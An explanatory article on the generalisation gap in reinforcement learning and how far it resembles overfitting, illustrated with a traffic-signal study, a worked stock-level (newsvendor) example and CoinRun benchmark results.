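# Why a reinforcement-learning policy tuned to one system can fail on others, and how far this resembles overfitting

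## What a policy, a system and a generalisation gap are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, acting on a system, receiving a numerical reward after each action, and shifting towards the actions that bring more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the program observes to an action. The system, also called the environment, is whatever the policy acts on. It has measurable properties, such as the rate at which cars arrive, the friction of a floor or the noise in a sensor. A policy tuned to one set of values for these properties can score close to the best possible on that system and do badly when the values change. Many researchers call this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits the noise in its data, and they compare a policy trained across many systems to a regularised model. Others think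 the analogy misdescribes the problem, or doubt that there is a problem.

Traffic lights provide an example of this effect. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control*, Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated four-way intersection on a single demand pattern (the number of vehicles per hour travelling from each approach to each exit). They compared it with actuated control, the usual kind in practice, in which vehicle detectors extend or end a green phase by fixed rules. They re-optimised the timings of the actuated control for every pattern they tested. On the pattern used for training, the trained controller cut average delay by between 11.1% and 30.0%, depending on the direction of travel. On the pattern least like that one, at 0.603 on a dissimilarity scale from 0 to 1, its eastbound delays were longer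 than under actuated control. On a pattern with a dissimilarity of only 0.216, it still outperformed actuated control for most directions.

A second controller, trained on three patterns at once, coped with the dissimilar pattern except on two lightly used left turns, and did only slightly worse than the first controller on the original pattern. Training on several patterns may not be the only reason, because one of the three was only 0.349 from the test pattern, closer than the pattern the first controller trained on. The study covers one hypothetical intersection with the simulator's default driver settings, so its percentages are not forecasts for real streets.

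### The Markov decision process

The standard description of a system is the Markov decision process, which Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, write as a list of six items:

$$M = (S, A, T, R, p_0, \gamma)$$

The traffic controller gives each item a concrete meaning.

- $S$ is the set of states. A state of the intersection consists of the number of vehicles in each lane and the time for which the current green has lasted.
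- $A$ is the set of actions: eight permitted pairs of green phases.
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The simulator supplies it, random arrivals included.
- $R(s, a)$ is the reward: minus the total delay of the vehicles at the intersection, suitably scaled.
- $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states.
- $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is the discount factor. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as one now. With the controller's value of 0.99, delay a hundred decisions away counts about 0.37 times as much as delay at once.

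"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Often the policy receives less than the full state. Vehicle counts, for instance, leave out speeds and positions. The process is then called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

The return of a policy $\pi$ in system $M$ is its expected discounted sum of rewards $r_t$, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest return:

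$$J_M(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad \pi^*_M = \arg\max_{\pi} J_M(\pi)$$

The subscript means that the expectation is taken over the transitions and starting states of one particular system. If eastbound arrivals double, $T$ changes, and the policy that maximises the return may change too. A policy is therefore optimal only with respect to a specified system.

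### Families of systems

Comparing systems requires a way to describe a whole family of them. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides one, in which the dynamics and rewards depend on a hidden static parameter called the context. In the paper's example, visitors to a website behave differently depending on their age, location, device and other factors, so the site has to infer the type of visitor and respond accordingly.

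Later work writes the context into the state. In the version that Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopted, a full state is a pair $(s, c)$. Each episode begins with a draw of $c$ from a distribution $p(c)$, and the context then stays put until the episode ends:

$$T\big((s', c') \mid (s, c), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c' \neq c$$

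Fixing the context $c$ at one value gives an ordinary Markov decision process $M_c$, which is a single system. Chance events within an episode do not change the context. For example, traffic in which cars arrive at random at an average of 300 an hour is one system, and traffic with an average of 600 an hour is another. The first traffic controller had trained on plenty of random variation within episodes but no changes of context.

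The context can change four parts of the system. Kirk and colleagues sorted 55 test environments by which of these parts vary, and in most environments more than one does.

| Part of the system | What changes with the context | Examples | Share of the 55 environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial states | where an episode starts, and so which states can occur | level layout, position of walls | 76% |
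| Observations | what the policy receives about a given state | colours, camera angle, sensor noise | 53% |
| Rewards | what counts as success | the goal, the price of delay | 36% |
| Dynamics | how the system responds to an action | arrival rates, friction, payload, motor delay | 35% |

Only one of the 55 varied the dynamics alone, mostly because it is easier to rearrange or recolour the objects in a simulator than to build one with adjustable physics. But demand rates and friction affect the dynamics, so much of the evidence on generalisation does not come from the kind of variation that an engineer with a warehouse or a robot is likely to worry about.

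Policies differ in how they handle the context. A tuned policy is optimised for a single value of $c$. A broad policy is trained on many values but receives only $s$. The most common way to train one is domain randomisation, which draws the system statistics at random from chosen ranges in simulation. An adaptive policy also receives $c$, or an estimate of it from recent observations. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a toy example that shows how the three differ. The context and the action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. A policy tuned to context 0 always chooses action 1, so it earns 1 in context 0 and 0 in context 1. If the two contexts are equally likely, a broad policy can earn at most one half on average, which it can achieve in both contexts by choosing actions with equal probability.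 An adaptive policy that receives the context earns 1 in both.

### The gap and three ways to test for it

Write $J(\pi; C)$ for the average return of a policy over a set of contexts $C$. The generalisation gap, as Kirk and colleagues define it, is

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = J(\pi; C_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; C_{\text{test}})$$

The formula is the same in supervised learning, except that the terms are subtracted in the opposite order because they measure error, and lower error is better. In the toy case, the policy tuned to context 0 has a gap of 1 when tested on context 1, while the coin-tosser has a gap of 0. But both policies get the same return over an even mixture of the two contexts, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a policy is good. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting the gap only alongside the test return.

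What a gap means depends on where the test systems come from.

If the test system is the training system, the gap is zero by construction, whatever the policy has learned.

If the test systems are new draws from the same source as the training systems, the setup matches the standard one in supervised learning. For example, in Procgen, a suite of computer-generated arcade games, the policy trains on 200 levels and is tested on the full range of levels the generator can produce. A generalisation gap can still appear because the training set is finite. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the typical outcome of maximising training return on a small number of systems, even when they come from the test distribution.

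If the test systems come from a different source than the training systems, there is a distribution shift, and a policy can fail no matter how many systems it was trained on. The standard example is moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot. The traffic controller is another example, since the experimenters deliberately chose test patterns unlike the training ones.

The line between familiar and unfamiliar systems is not always sharp. Kirk and colleagues imagine a policy trained on friction values from 0.5 to 1 with gravity at 1, and on gravity values from 0.5 to 1 with friction at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that the policy has seen separately but not together. A test with friction at 0.2 is outside the training range, and they see no reason to expect a standard method to handle it. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*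 (2026) builds this distinction into its experiments, with one set of contexts for training, one for tests inside the training distribution and one for tests outside it. These are all tests of zero-shot transfer, meaning that the policy gets no further training on the new system.

In their survey, Kirk and colleagues also sort test protocols by whether the policy may train on a single context, a small set, or all but a few held-out cases. The last is the least demanding, since it checks for little more than memorisation, but they would make it the minimum standard for the whole field. They group the remedies by what they change. Some make training more like the test, as do domain randomisation and data augmentation, which alters the training observations at random. Others build in assumptions about how training and test will differ, or let the policy adapt during an episode. A last group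 addresses problems specific to reinforcement learning or improves the optimisation. Kirk and colleagues doubt that any method helps in every setting, because the problems vary so widely that a gain in one could be a loss in another.

### Overfitting and regularisation in curve fitting

Curve fitting gives a simple example of overfitting in supervised learning. *Underfitting vs. Overfitting*, a worked example that accompanies the Python library scikit-learn, fits polynomials of degree 1, 4 and 15 to 30 points taken from part of a cosine curve, with a little random noise added. To score each degree, it splits the points into ten groups, fits the polynomial to nine of them and measures the squared error on the tenth, repeating this until each group has been left out once. The average errors are 0.41 for degree 1, 0.043 for degree 4 and about 180 million for degree 15.

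The polynomial of degree 15 has sixteen coefficients to fit 27 points, enough freedom to bend towards the noise in them. This is overfitting, where a curve fits chance features of a finite sample and so performs better on that sample than on new draws from the same source. The straight line underfits. It cannot follow the cosine, so it misses both the points it was fitted to and the ones held out.

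The spread across the ten groups is three times the average of 180 million, as happens when one group supplies practically all of the error. The code sorts the points before splitting them, so the first and last groups lie outside the range of points used to fit the curve. Most of the error very probably comes from extending an overfitted curve past the edge of its data, so even a textbook example of overfitting can include some distribution shift.

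Regularisation is any constraint or penalty in training that is meant to improve performance on unseen cases, possibly at the expense of performance on the training cases. One example is a cap on the degree. Another is L2 regularisation, which adds the sum of the squared coefficients to the training error and so penalises large ones. A cap at degree 4 helps a great deal, but a stricter cap at degree 1 gives an error more than nine times as large. Calling a model "regularised" therefore describes how it was trained and doesn't guarantee that it performs well. Similarly, a broad policy may resemble the curve of degree 4, or it may resemble the straight line and be equally mediocre everywhere, as the coin-tosser is.

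The counterpart of noise is harder to identify for a policy than for a curve. The first traffic controller received newly randomised arrivals in each run, so it can hardly have memorised one particular hour of traffic. It seems to have fitted the demand pattern, a real and stable feature of its system. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, use "overfitting" for any large generalisation gap. The controller overfitted in that sense, but it is not obvious that it did in the narrower sense of fitting accidents of a sample.

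### Why the gap went unseen

For years, progress in reinforcement learning was mostly measured on the environment a policy had trained on, where the generalisation gap has to be zero. The standard benchmarks, the Atari video games and the physics simulator MuJoCo, worked this way, whereas separate test data is standard in supervised learning. Simulators add to the problem because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, they are finite, deterministic programs whose only noise comes from a random seed. With a fixed seed and enough data, a policy will memorise the simulator. This can't be detected from the training score alone: *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents with optimal rewards in training could differ drastically in the test.

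In 2009 Shimon Whiteson and others proposed sampling from varied versions of the classic control tasks, as *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recounts. Two years later Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues argued in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning is especially prone to "environment overfitting". In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues still called it customary to train and test on the same environments. They suspected that this also explained why deep reinforcement learning made so little use of regularisation, which brings no visible benefit when there is no gap between training and test performance.

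Kwesiga and colleagues list several traffic studies that still test a controller on the demand it trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to hold out whole scenarios, such as high-load days and link failures, as well as random seeds. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* that language-model agents are still usually tested in their training environment. The team trained a small model on AlfWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and its score there rose from 13.2 to 91.8, but its average gain across four other environments was 4.9 points. Those environments also differ in the actions they offer, so they fall outside a contextual Markov decision process in the strict sense. This makes weak transfer between them less surprising than the traffic result.

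### Three views of the gap

One view is that the gap is ordinary overfitting, which more training systems and better regularisation should cure. The best-known evidence for this comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built to study the problem. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that limited training leaves an agent unsure which system it faces. This turns even a fully observed task into a partially observed one, the "epistemic POMDP", which requires different behaviour. A third view is that a tuned policy is right for its own system and a gap elsewhere is no defect. This fits Biedenkapp's remark that policies trained over a range of systems are often suboptimal on the individual systems within it.

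## A worked example: one stock rule and two demand rates

A shop choosing how much to stock is about the simplest case in which a tuned policy can fail, because the whole policy is a single number. This example uses a fictional shop with invented costs to separate two kinds of loss that real experiments usually mix.

At the start of each period the shop tops up its stock to a level $S$, and the delivery arrives at once. Customers then ask for a random quantity. Each unit left over costs 1, and each missed sale costs 9. In the corresponding Markov decision process, the state is the stock left over, the action is the size of the order and the reward is minus the cost. Every period starts from the same level after delivery, so its cost doesn't depend on earlier periods, and the expected cost of one period is enough to rank the policies. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem,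 after a seller who has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. *VC Theory for Inventory Policies* (Xie, Ma and Xin, 2024) studies policies that order up to a fixed level as one of the simple classes to which a reinforcement learner can be restricted.

Demand is uniform, so every quantity in its range is equally likely. It runs from 0 to 10 in the quiet system and from 0 to 20 in the busy one. The upper limit, $L$, is the context.

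### The cost of a stock level

For a level $S$ no higher than $L$, demand falls short of the stock with probability $S/L$, and then leaves $S/2$ units unsold on average. It exceeds the stock with probability $(L-S)/L$, and the shop then misses $(L-S)/2$ sales on average, at 9 each. Above $L$ the shop never runs out and pays only for leftovers. The expected cost is therefore

$$C_L(S) = \frac{S^2 + 9(L-S)^2}{2L} \ \text{ for } S \le L, \qquad C_L(S) = S - \frac{L}{2} \ \text{ for } S > L$$

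One more unit of stock costs 1 if it stays on the shelf and saves 9 if it sells. The two balance at the level that demand stays below with probability $9/(9+1) = 0.9$, which Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, call the critical quantile. The best level is thus $0.9L$, which is 9 in the quiet system and 18 in the busy one. Completing the square shows what a wrong level costs:

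$$C_L(S) = 0.45L + \frac{5}{L}\,(S - 0.9L)^2 \ \text{ for } S \le L$$

No policy can avoid the first term, which is 4.50 in the quiet system and 9.00 in the busy one. The second term is the penalty for missing the best level, and it grows with the square of the distance from that level.

### Mismatch

| Policy | Level | Cost in the quiet system | Cost in the busy system | Average at equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
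| Tuned to the quiet system | 9 | 4.50 | 29.25 | 16.88 |
| Tuned to the busy system | 18 | 13.00 | 9.00 | 11.00 |
| Broad | 16 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 10.50 |
| Adaptive, knows the system | 9 or 18 | 4.50 | 9.00 | 6.75 |

Level 9 is the best stock level for the quiet system, but it costs 29.25 in the busy one, where the shop runs out in 55% of periods instead of 10%. The generalisation gap is 24.75. Of this, 4.50 is because the busy system is more expensive even under the best policy, and the other 20.25 is the penalty for stocking 9 instead of 18. We call this penalty "mismatch", meaning the loss from using one system's best policy in another. The shop could have calculated level 9 from the exact distribution of quiet demand, without a single observation, so the penalty does not come from fitting noise.

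If the two systems are equally likely and the shop must use one level in both, it should treat demand as an equal mixture of the two. Mixed demand stays below a level $S$ between 10 and 20 with probability $\tfrac12 + S/40$, which reaches 0.9 at $S = 16$. This broad level is well above 13.5, the midpoint of the two tuned levels, because missed sales cost much more than leftovers. Compared with the level tuned to the quiet system, it cuts the average cost from 16.88 to 10.50 but more than doubles the cost in the quiet system. The level tuned to the busy system does almost as well, with an average cost of 11.00. A tuned policy is therefore not always fragile, since the result depends on which system the shop tuned to and which mistakes are expensive.

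*Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers a coffee retailer that has to stock a new product with no sales history, using the records of related products. One simple method is to pool all the records and optimise against the pool, which is how the fictional shop arrives at its broad level of 16. Li and colleagues prefer to optimise against the worst distribution in a set learned from the related products. A crude version of their idea, minimising the larger of the shop's two costs, gives a stock level of about 15.53 and a cost of 10.53 in either system. This method doesn't require knowing how likely each system is, and here its average cost is only 0.03 higher than at the broad level.

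### Sampling error

Now suppose the shop stays in the quiet system but doesn't know the distribution of demand. It has a record of nine past demands, and it picks the stock level that would have cost least on them. Besbes and Mouchtaki show that with $n$ observations this rule, known as sample average approximation, selects the $\lceil 0.9n \rceil$-th smallest observation. For nine observations, $0.9n$ is 8.1, which rounds up to 9, so the shop stocks the largest demand on record.

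The largest of nine quiet demands is 9 on average, exactly the best level. But it varies from one record to the next, with a variance of 0.82, and because the penalty is squared, stocking too much after one record doesn't make up for stocking too little after another. On new demand the expected cost is

$$4.50 + \tfrac12 \times 0.82 = 4.91$$

Besbes and Mouchtaki's general formula for the cost on new demand gives the same figure. On the nine recorded demands, the shop would never have run out, so its only cost is for leftovers. In expectation, that cost is the largest demand minus the average demand, or $9 - 5 = 4.00$.

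The chosen level's expected cost on the sample is 4.00, below the lowest long-run cost of any level, 4.50. The shop chose the level because it did well on these nine demands, so its cost on them understates its long-run cost of 4.91. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, call this bias the "optimizer's curse" and relate it to overfitting. Of the 0.91 gap between the two costs, 0.50 is the amount by which the sample cost falls below the best level's long-run cost, and 0.41 is a real loss compared with using the best level. That loss is the sampling error, which is overfitting in the narrow sense.

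More data shrinks the gap between the expected cost on the sample and on new demand. With 99 observations, the rule picks the 90th smallest, and the expected costs are 4.45 on the sample and 4.54 on new demand. The improvement isn't steady, though. With ten observations, the rule picks the second largest, and the expected cost on new demand rises to 5.45. Every level between the two largest demands fits the ten observations equally well, and the rule takes the lowest of them. In their worst-case analysis, Besbes and Mouchtaki also found that an extra observation sometimes raises the loss.

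Uniform demand is also a fairly easy case for the shop. With ten observations, the shop's cost is 21% above the best possible, compared with 49.3% in the worst case over all demand distributions. In the worst cases, demand is either zero or a fixed amount, so a wrong guess produces the largest possible error.

### Different losses, different cures

The two losses can occur together. Suppose that the shop sets its level from nine quiet demands and then finds itself in the busy system. Its expected cost splits exactly into three parts:

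$$29.45 = \underbrace{9.00}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{20.25}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{0.20}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

With 99 quiet demands, the sampling error falls to 0.02, but the mismatch stays at 20.25, and no amount of additional quiet-demand data would change it.

This split holds beyond the example. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a performance guarantee with one part for estimation error, which vanishes as the sample grows, and another for distribution shift, which does not depend on sample size. *Beyond IID* (Besbes, Ma and Mouchtaki, 2022) finds that even with unlimited past data, the worst-case loss in the newsvendor problem remains proportional to the distance between past and future demand. No rule for turning past demand into a stock level improves on that rate.

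Such shifts occur in practice. Liu and colleagues tracked daily demand for one brand of drinking water over a year and computed 95% confidence intervals for each month's mean and variance. The next month's mean fell inside the interval in only 2 of 11 cases, and the next month's variance in only 1.

More data from the same source, a steadier rule and a narrower class of policies can each reduce sampling error. Besbes and Mouchtaki's optimal policy is steadier because it mixes two neighbouring observations instead of relying on one. It needs 50 observations to guarantee a loss of at most 10%, while the simple rule needs 71. On restricting the class of policies, Xie and colleagues show that for a single stock level the expected difference between cost on the sample and cost on new demand shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of demand histories. A rule with separate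 levels for when to reorder and how far to refill has a slightly larger error, which grows slowly with the length of the histories.

None of these remedies raises the level from 9 towards 18. A penalty on high stock levels, the closest analogue of L2 regularisation, would push the level below 9 and make things worse. Correcting the mismatch requires information about the busy system: demand records from it, some idea of how likely it is, or a way to recognise it.

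The advice to collect more data assumes that the shop sees demand in full, as it does in the example. A real shop usually sees only its sales, so with 9 units in stock, demands of 10 and 20 are both recorded as 9. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) shows that if past stock always stayed below a fixed level lower than the highest possible demand, more of these censored records alone cannot eliminate the worst-case loss. Deliberately overstocking a few times helps a lot because it reveals the full demand. In the paper's calculation with 50 observations, replacing one censored record with a fully observed demand cut the worst-case loss of a standard method by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%.

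The other qualification is that the shop must care about average cost. Besbes and Rieger (2026), in *Beyond Expected Profit*, judge the same rule by its worst outcomes, including the risk of an unlucky sample. By that measure, the rule's loss never disappears for some demand distributions, however large the sample.

The meaning of "overfitting" is no more settled here than in reinforcement learning. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, reserve the term for cases where the sample is too small and treat distribution shift as a separate problem. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (2022) uses it more broadly, for errors from several sources, of which statistical error is perhaps the mildest. Calling level 9 overfitted is harmless unless it leads the shop to collect another thousand demands at the quiet rate, which would not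 fix a problem caused by a change in the rate.

### How likely must the busy system be?

Equal odds were an arbitrary choice. Let $q$ be the chance that the shop is in the busy system. The expected costs of the two levels are then

$$\text{level 9: } 4.50 + 24.75q, \qquad \text{level 16: } 11 - q$$

They are equal at $q = 6.5/25.75$, or about 0.25. Below that, the policy tuned to the quiet system beats level 16, even though it fails badly on the busy system. The level tuned to the busy system costs $13 - 4q$, which is less than level 16 costs once $q$ exceeds two thirds. Level 16 therefore beats both tuned policies only when $q$ is between about 0.25 and two thirds.

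But 16 is the best single level only when the two demand rates are equally likely. For other values of $q$, the best level is $18/(2-q)$ when $q \le 0.2$ and $20 - 2/q$ when $q > 0.2$.

| Chance of the busy system | Cost of level 9 | Cost of level 16 | Best single level | Cost of that level | Cost if the shop knows the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.50 | 11.00 | 9.00 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.10 | 6.98 | 10.90 | 9.47 | 6.87 | 4.95 |
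| 0.25 | 10.69 | 10.75 | 12.00 | 9.75 | 5.63 |
| 0.50 | 16.88 | 10.50 | 16.00 | 10.50 | 6.75 |
| 0.90 | 26.78 | 10.10 | 17.78 | 9.39 | 8.55 |

Near the break-even point, levels 9 and 16 are equally poor choices, and a level of 12 costs about 1 less per period than either. A broad policy therefore works well only if the mix of systems it was tuned for is close to the real one. If the shop prepared for equal odds and the busy system turned up one time in ten, it would pay 10.90 per period, compared with 6.98 if it had ignored the busy system.

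If the shop has the odds right, hedging can never do worse on average than tuning to one system, but it may gain very little. At $q = 0.1$, the best hedge raises the level from 9 to about 9.47 and saves only 0.11 per period. If the shop knew which system it was in, it would save 2.03, about nineteen times as much. This is why learned inventory policies that estimate demand while in use, such as the one in *Zero-shot Generalization in Inventory Management* (2024), are attractive.

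## The view that the gap is ordinary overfitting

On this view, each training system is a data point, and one demand pattern or a set of 200 game levels is a sample from a larger population of systems. Training fits the policy to that sample, including its accidental features. The policy then does worse on the rest of the population for the same reason that the degree-15 polynomial did worse on held-out points, so the remedy is to train on a larger sample of systems.

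A defender of this view would answer the objection that level 9 in the stock example came from the exact distribution of quiet demand, and so fitted no noise, by counting systems instead of customers. However many customers the shop has served, they all belong to one system. Suppose the shop is part of a chain with equal numbers of quiet and busy shops, and head office sets one stock level for all of them after studying a single shop picked at random. The level will be 9 or 18. On average it costs 6.75 per period in the studied shop and 13.94 across the chain, a gap of 7.19. If head office studies many shops, it will choose 16, which removes the gap because it costs 10.50 in both the studied shops and the others.

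However, only 3.44 of the reduction in the gap comes from the chain's costs falling. The other 3.75 comes from costs rising in the studied shops. How well the overfitting view suits a problem depends largely on this split. If one policy can do well in every system, training on more systems raises the test score and barely lowers the training score. If no such policy exists, training on more systems closes the gap partly by making the policy worse where it used to be good.

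### Systems as data points

The correspondence with supervised learning runs as follows.

| Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning across systems |
|---|---|
| A data point | A system, that is, one draw of the context $c$ |
| A model | A policy |
| The loss on a data point | Minus the return in that system |
| The average loss on the training data | Minus the average return on the training systems |
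| The expected loss on new data | Minus the expected return over all systems in $p(c)$ |

*PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) calls the analogy precise. It treats a set of example environments as the training data and converts theorems about supervised learning into guarantees on a policy's expected cost in new environments.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, draw a similar comparison with episodes as the data points, but the analogy is imperfect. Changing the model in supervised learning changes the loss on each example but not the examples themselves, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward function stays the same and the examples change, because a different policy visits different states. For instance, a traffic controller that favours eastbound cars will produce data full of long northbound queues. Common training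 methods collect fresh episodes as the policy changes, so they lack the fixed source of data that the standard theorems assume.

Wang and colleagues get around this by drawing all the randomness in advance. For example, one could list every car's arrival time before the episode begins. Given that list, the policy fully determines what happens, and one can compare any two policies on the same list. The list then serves as the data point, and its distribution doesn't depend on the policy. They call problems that allow this "reparameterizable" and prove guarantees that depend partly on how smoothly the transitions, the reward and the policy vary.

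The difficulty is milder for whole systems. The simulator draws each system, such as a level or a demand pattern, before the policy acts, so the policy influences which states it meets within a system but not which systems it gets.

The diagnosis also depends on what counts as a data point. Wang and colleagues split the gap into an intrinsic part, which comes from the randomness of a fixed source and resembles overfitting, and an external part, which comes from a change in the environment and resembles transfer learning. They class the gap in CoinRun as mostly external because training and testing use different numbers of levels. But the same generator produces both sets of levels, so if each level is a data point, the gap is ordinary sampling error. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) treat levels as data points in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* and apply one of the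 intrinsic bounds to a sample of levels.

### How many systems are enough?

A short calculation gives a rough answer. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that the training set holds $N$ systems drawn independently from $p(c)$, and that training picks one policy from a finite set $\Pi$ fixed in advance. Let $\hat J(\pi)$ be a policy's average return on the $N$ systems and $J(\pi)$ its average over the whole population. For a policy that someone chose before looking at the systems, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two averages differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

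$$P\big(|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$$

Training, however, chooses the policy by its return on the sample, so it tends to pick one for which the sample was lucky. The remedy is to demand that no policy in $\Pi$ be off by more than $\varepsilon$. The chance that at least one is off is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $2|\Pi|e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this sum equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

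$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Wang and colleagues give the same bound for episodes. With a million policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.13 for 500 systems and 0.023 for 16,000. For one system it is 2.96, which is uninformative because the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound therefore gives no guarantee on other demand patterns for a policy trained on only one, however long it trained. The bound grows slowly with the number of candidate policies because it depends only on the logarithm of that number. With 500 systems, it would still be 0.06 for a single policy fixed in advance.

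For neural networks, counting policies gives no useful limit on the gap. The smaller of the two main networks in the CoinRun experiments has about 600,000 parameters, by Song and colleagues' count. At 32 bits each, these allow up to $2^{19{,}200{,}000}$ policies, and the limit stays above 1 until the training set reaches about 6.7 million levels. In practice, a few thousand levels are enough to close much of the gap, so the count greatly overstates how much of the network's flexibility training uses. Song and colleagues also tested several more refined measures of network complexity, taken from supervised learning, on a simple control problem, but these predicted the gap very poorly.

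### CoinRun

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues used the game CoinRun to measure how the gap depends on the number of training levels. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. Touching an obstacle ends the game. A seed determines each level, so the supply of levels is practically endless.

They trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and a ninth on an unlimited supply, of which it saw about 2 million. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. They then tested each one on new levels without further training, and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer network and by a deeper one.

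| Training levels | Three-layer, training | Three-layer, test | Deeper, training | Deeper, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

This is still some of the best evidence for the overfitting view, because training and test levels come from the same source and the gap shrinks steadily as the number of training levels grows. For the three-layer network, Cobbe and colleagues call the overfitting substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000, far more levels than earlier studies of transfer had used. They also found that standard regularisers narrowed the gap, as expected if it were ordinary overfitting.

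The gap also narrowed mainly because the test score rose. When training went from 100 levels to an unbounded supply, the deeper network's test score rose by 31.7 points, while its training score fell by 1.3. A single policy can evidently do well on almost every CoinRun level, whereas no single stock level suits both kinds of shop.

The results also show that the million-policy figure is rough. With 500 levels, the three-layer network had a gap of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about twice the limit of 0.13. For the bound to allow a gap that large, training would have to choose among more than $10^{30}$ policies. The deeper network needed far fewer levels than the three-layer one, although it has slightly more parameters, so the game alone doesn't determine how many systems are enough.

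The results were less simple in two other games. In one of them, RandomMazes, where the agent sees only the part of the maze around it, the gap was 24 points with 1,000 mazes and still 12 with 16,000. It disappeared only at 128,000.

In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with many coins and moving monsters, the test score rose from 2.2 with 100 levels to 15.9 with an unbounded supply. The training score fell from 14.0 to 10.4 at 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0. In supervised learning, a larger training set generally lowers the training score. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum, in which varied levels are more likely to teach skills that help on other training levels. The agents had not finished learning after 2 billion steps, so part of the effect may be faster learning rather than a better final policy. Either way, the extra levels improved play on the training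 levels themselves, which is more than a reduction in overfitting.

The opposite extreme is a single training level. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score there but often scored below a random policy on other levels. Training on four levels improved the test scores only marginally. A policy that had simply learned too little should score about as well as random play, so a lower score suggests it had learned habits that hurt it on other levels.

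### What the policy fits

If the gap comes from sampling error, it should shrink as training levels are added, but the shrinkage doesn't show which chance features the policy has fitted. Zhang and colleagues planted such a feature in their experiments on continuous control. They divided the range of a state variable into three bins and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each bin by a random number between −1 and 1. Each random seed had its own fixed set of multipliers. Policies trained on one seed learned the random rewards, while those trained on 100 seeds could not memorise so many and learned the true reward instead, as long as enough of it was left. This is overfitting in the narrow sense, because the planted rewards carried no information about other seeds.

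In the same study, harder tasks needed more training seeds. When the task was to throw a ball into a box, the average return on new seeds was −101 after training on one seed, −53 after five and −50 after 100. When there were five boxes and one was named as the target, the policy overfitted even with 100 seeds. With one seed, its test performance improved slightly and then declined as training continued, a familiar pattern in supervised learning.

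#### Spurious features of the observation

A policy can also fit parts of the observation that have nothing to do with how the system works. Song and colleagues call this observational overfitting. They trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, with a reward for moving right, and tested them on 11 others. Maps of what influenced the agent's decisions highlighted the timer, scoreboard, clouds and background textures, all of which change as the player progresses. An agent that received only the scoreboard still reached the target score in training. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs.

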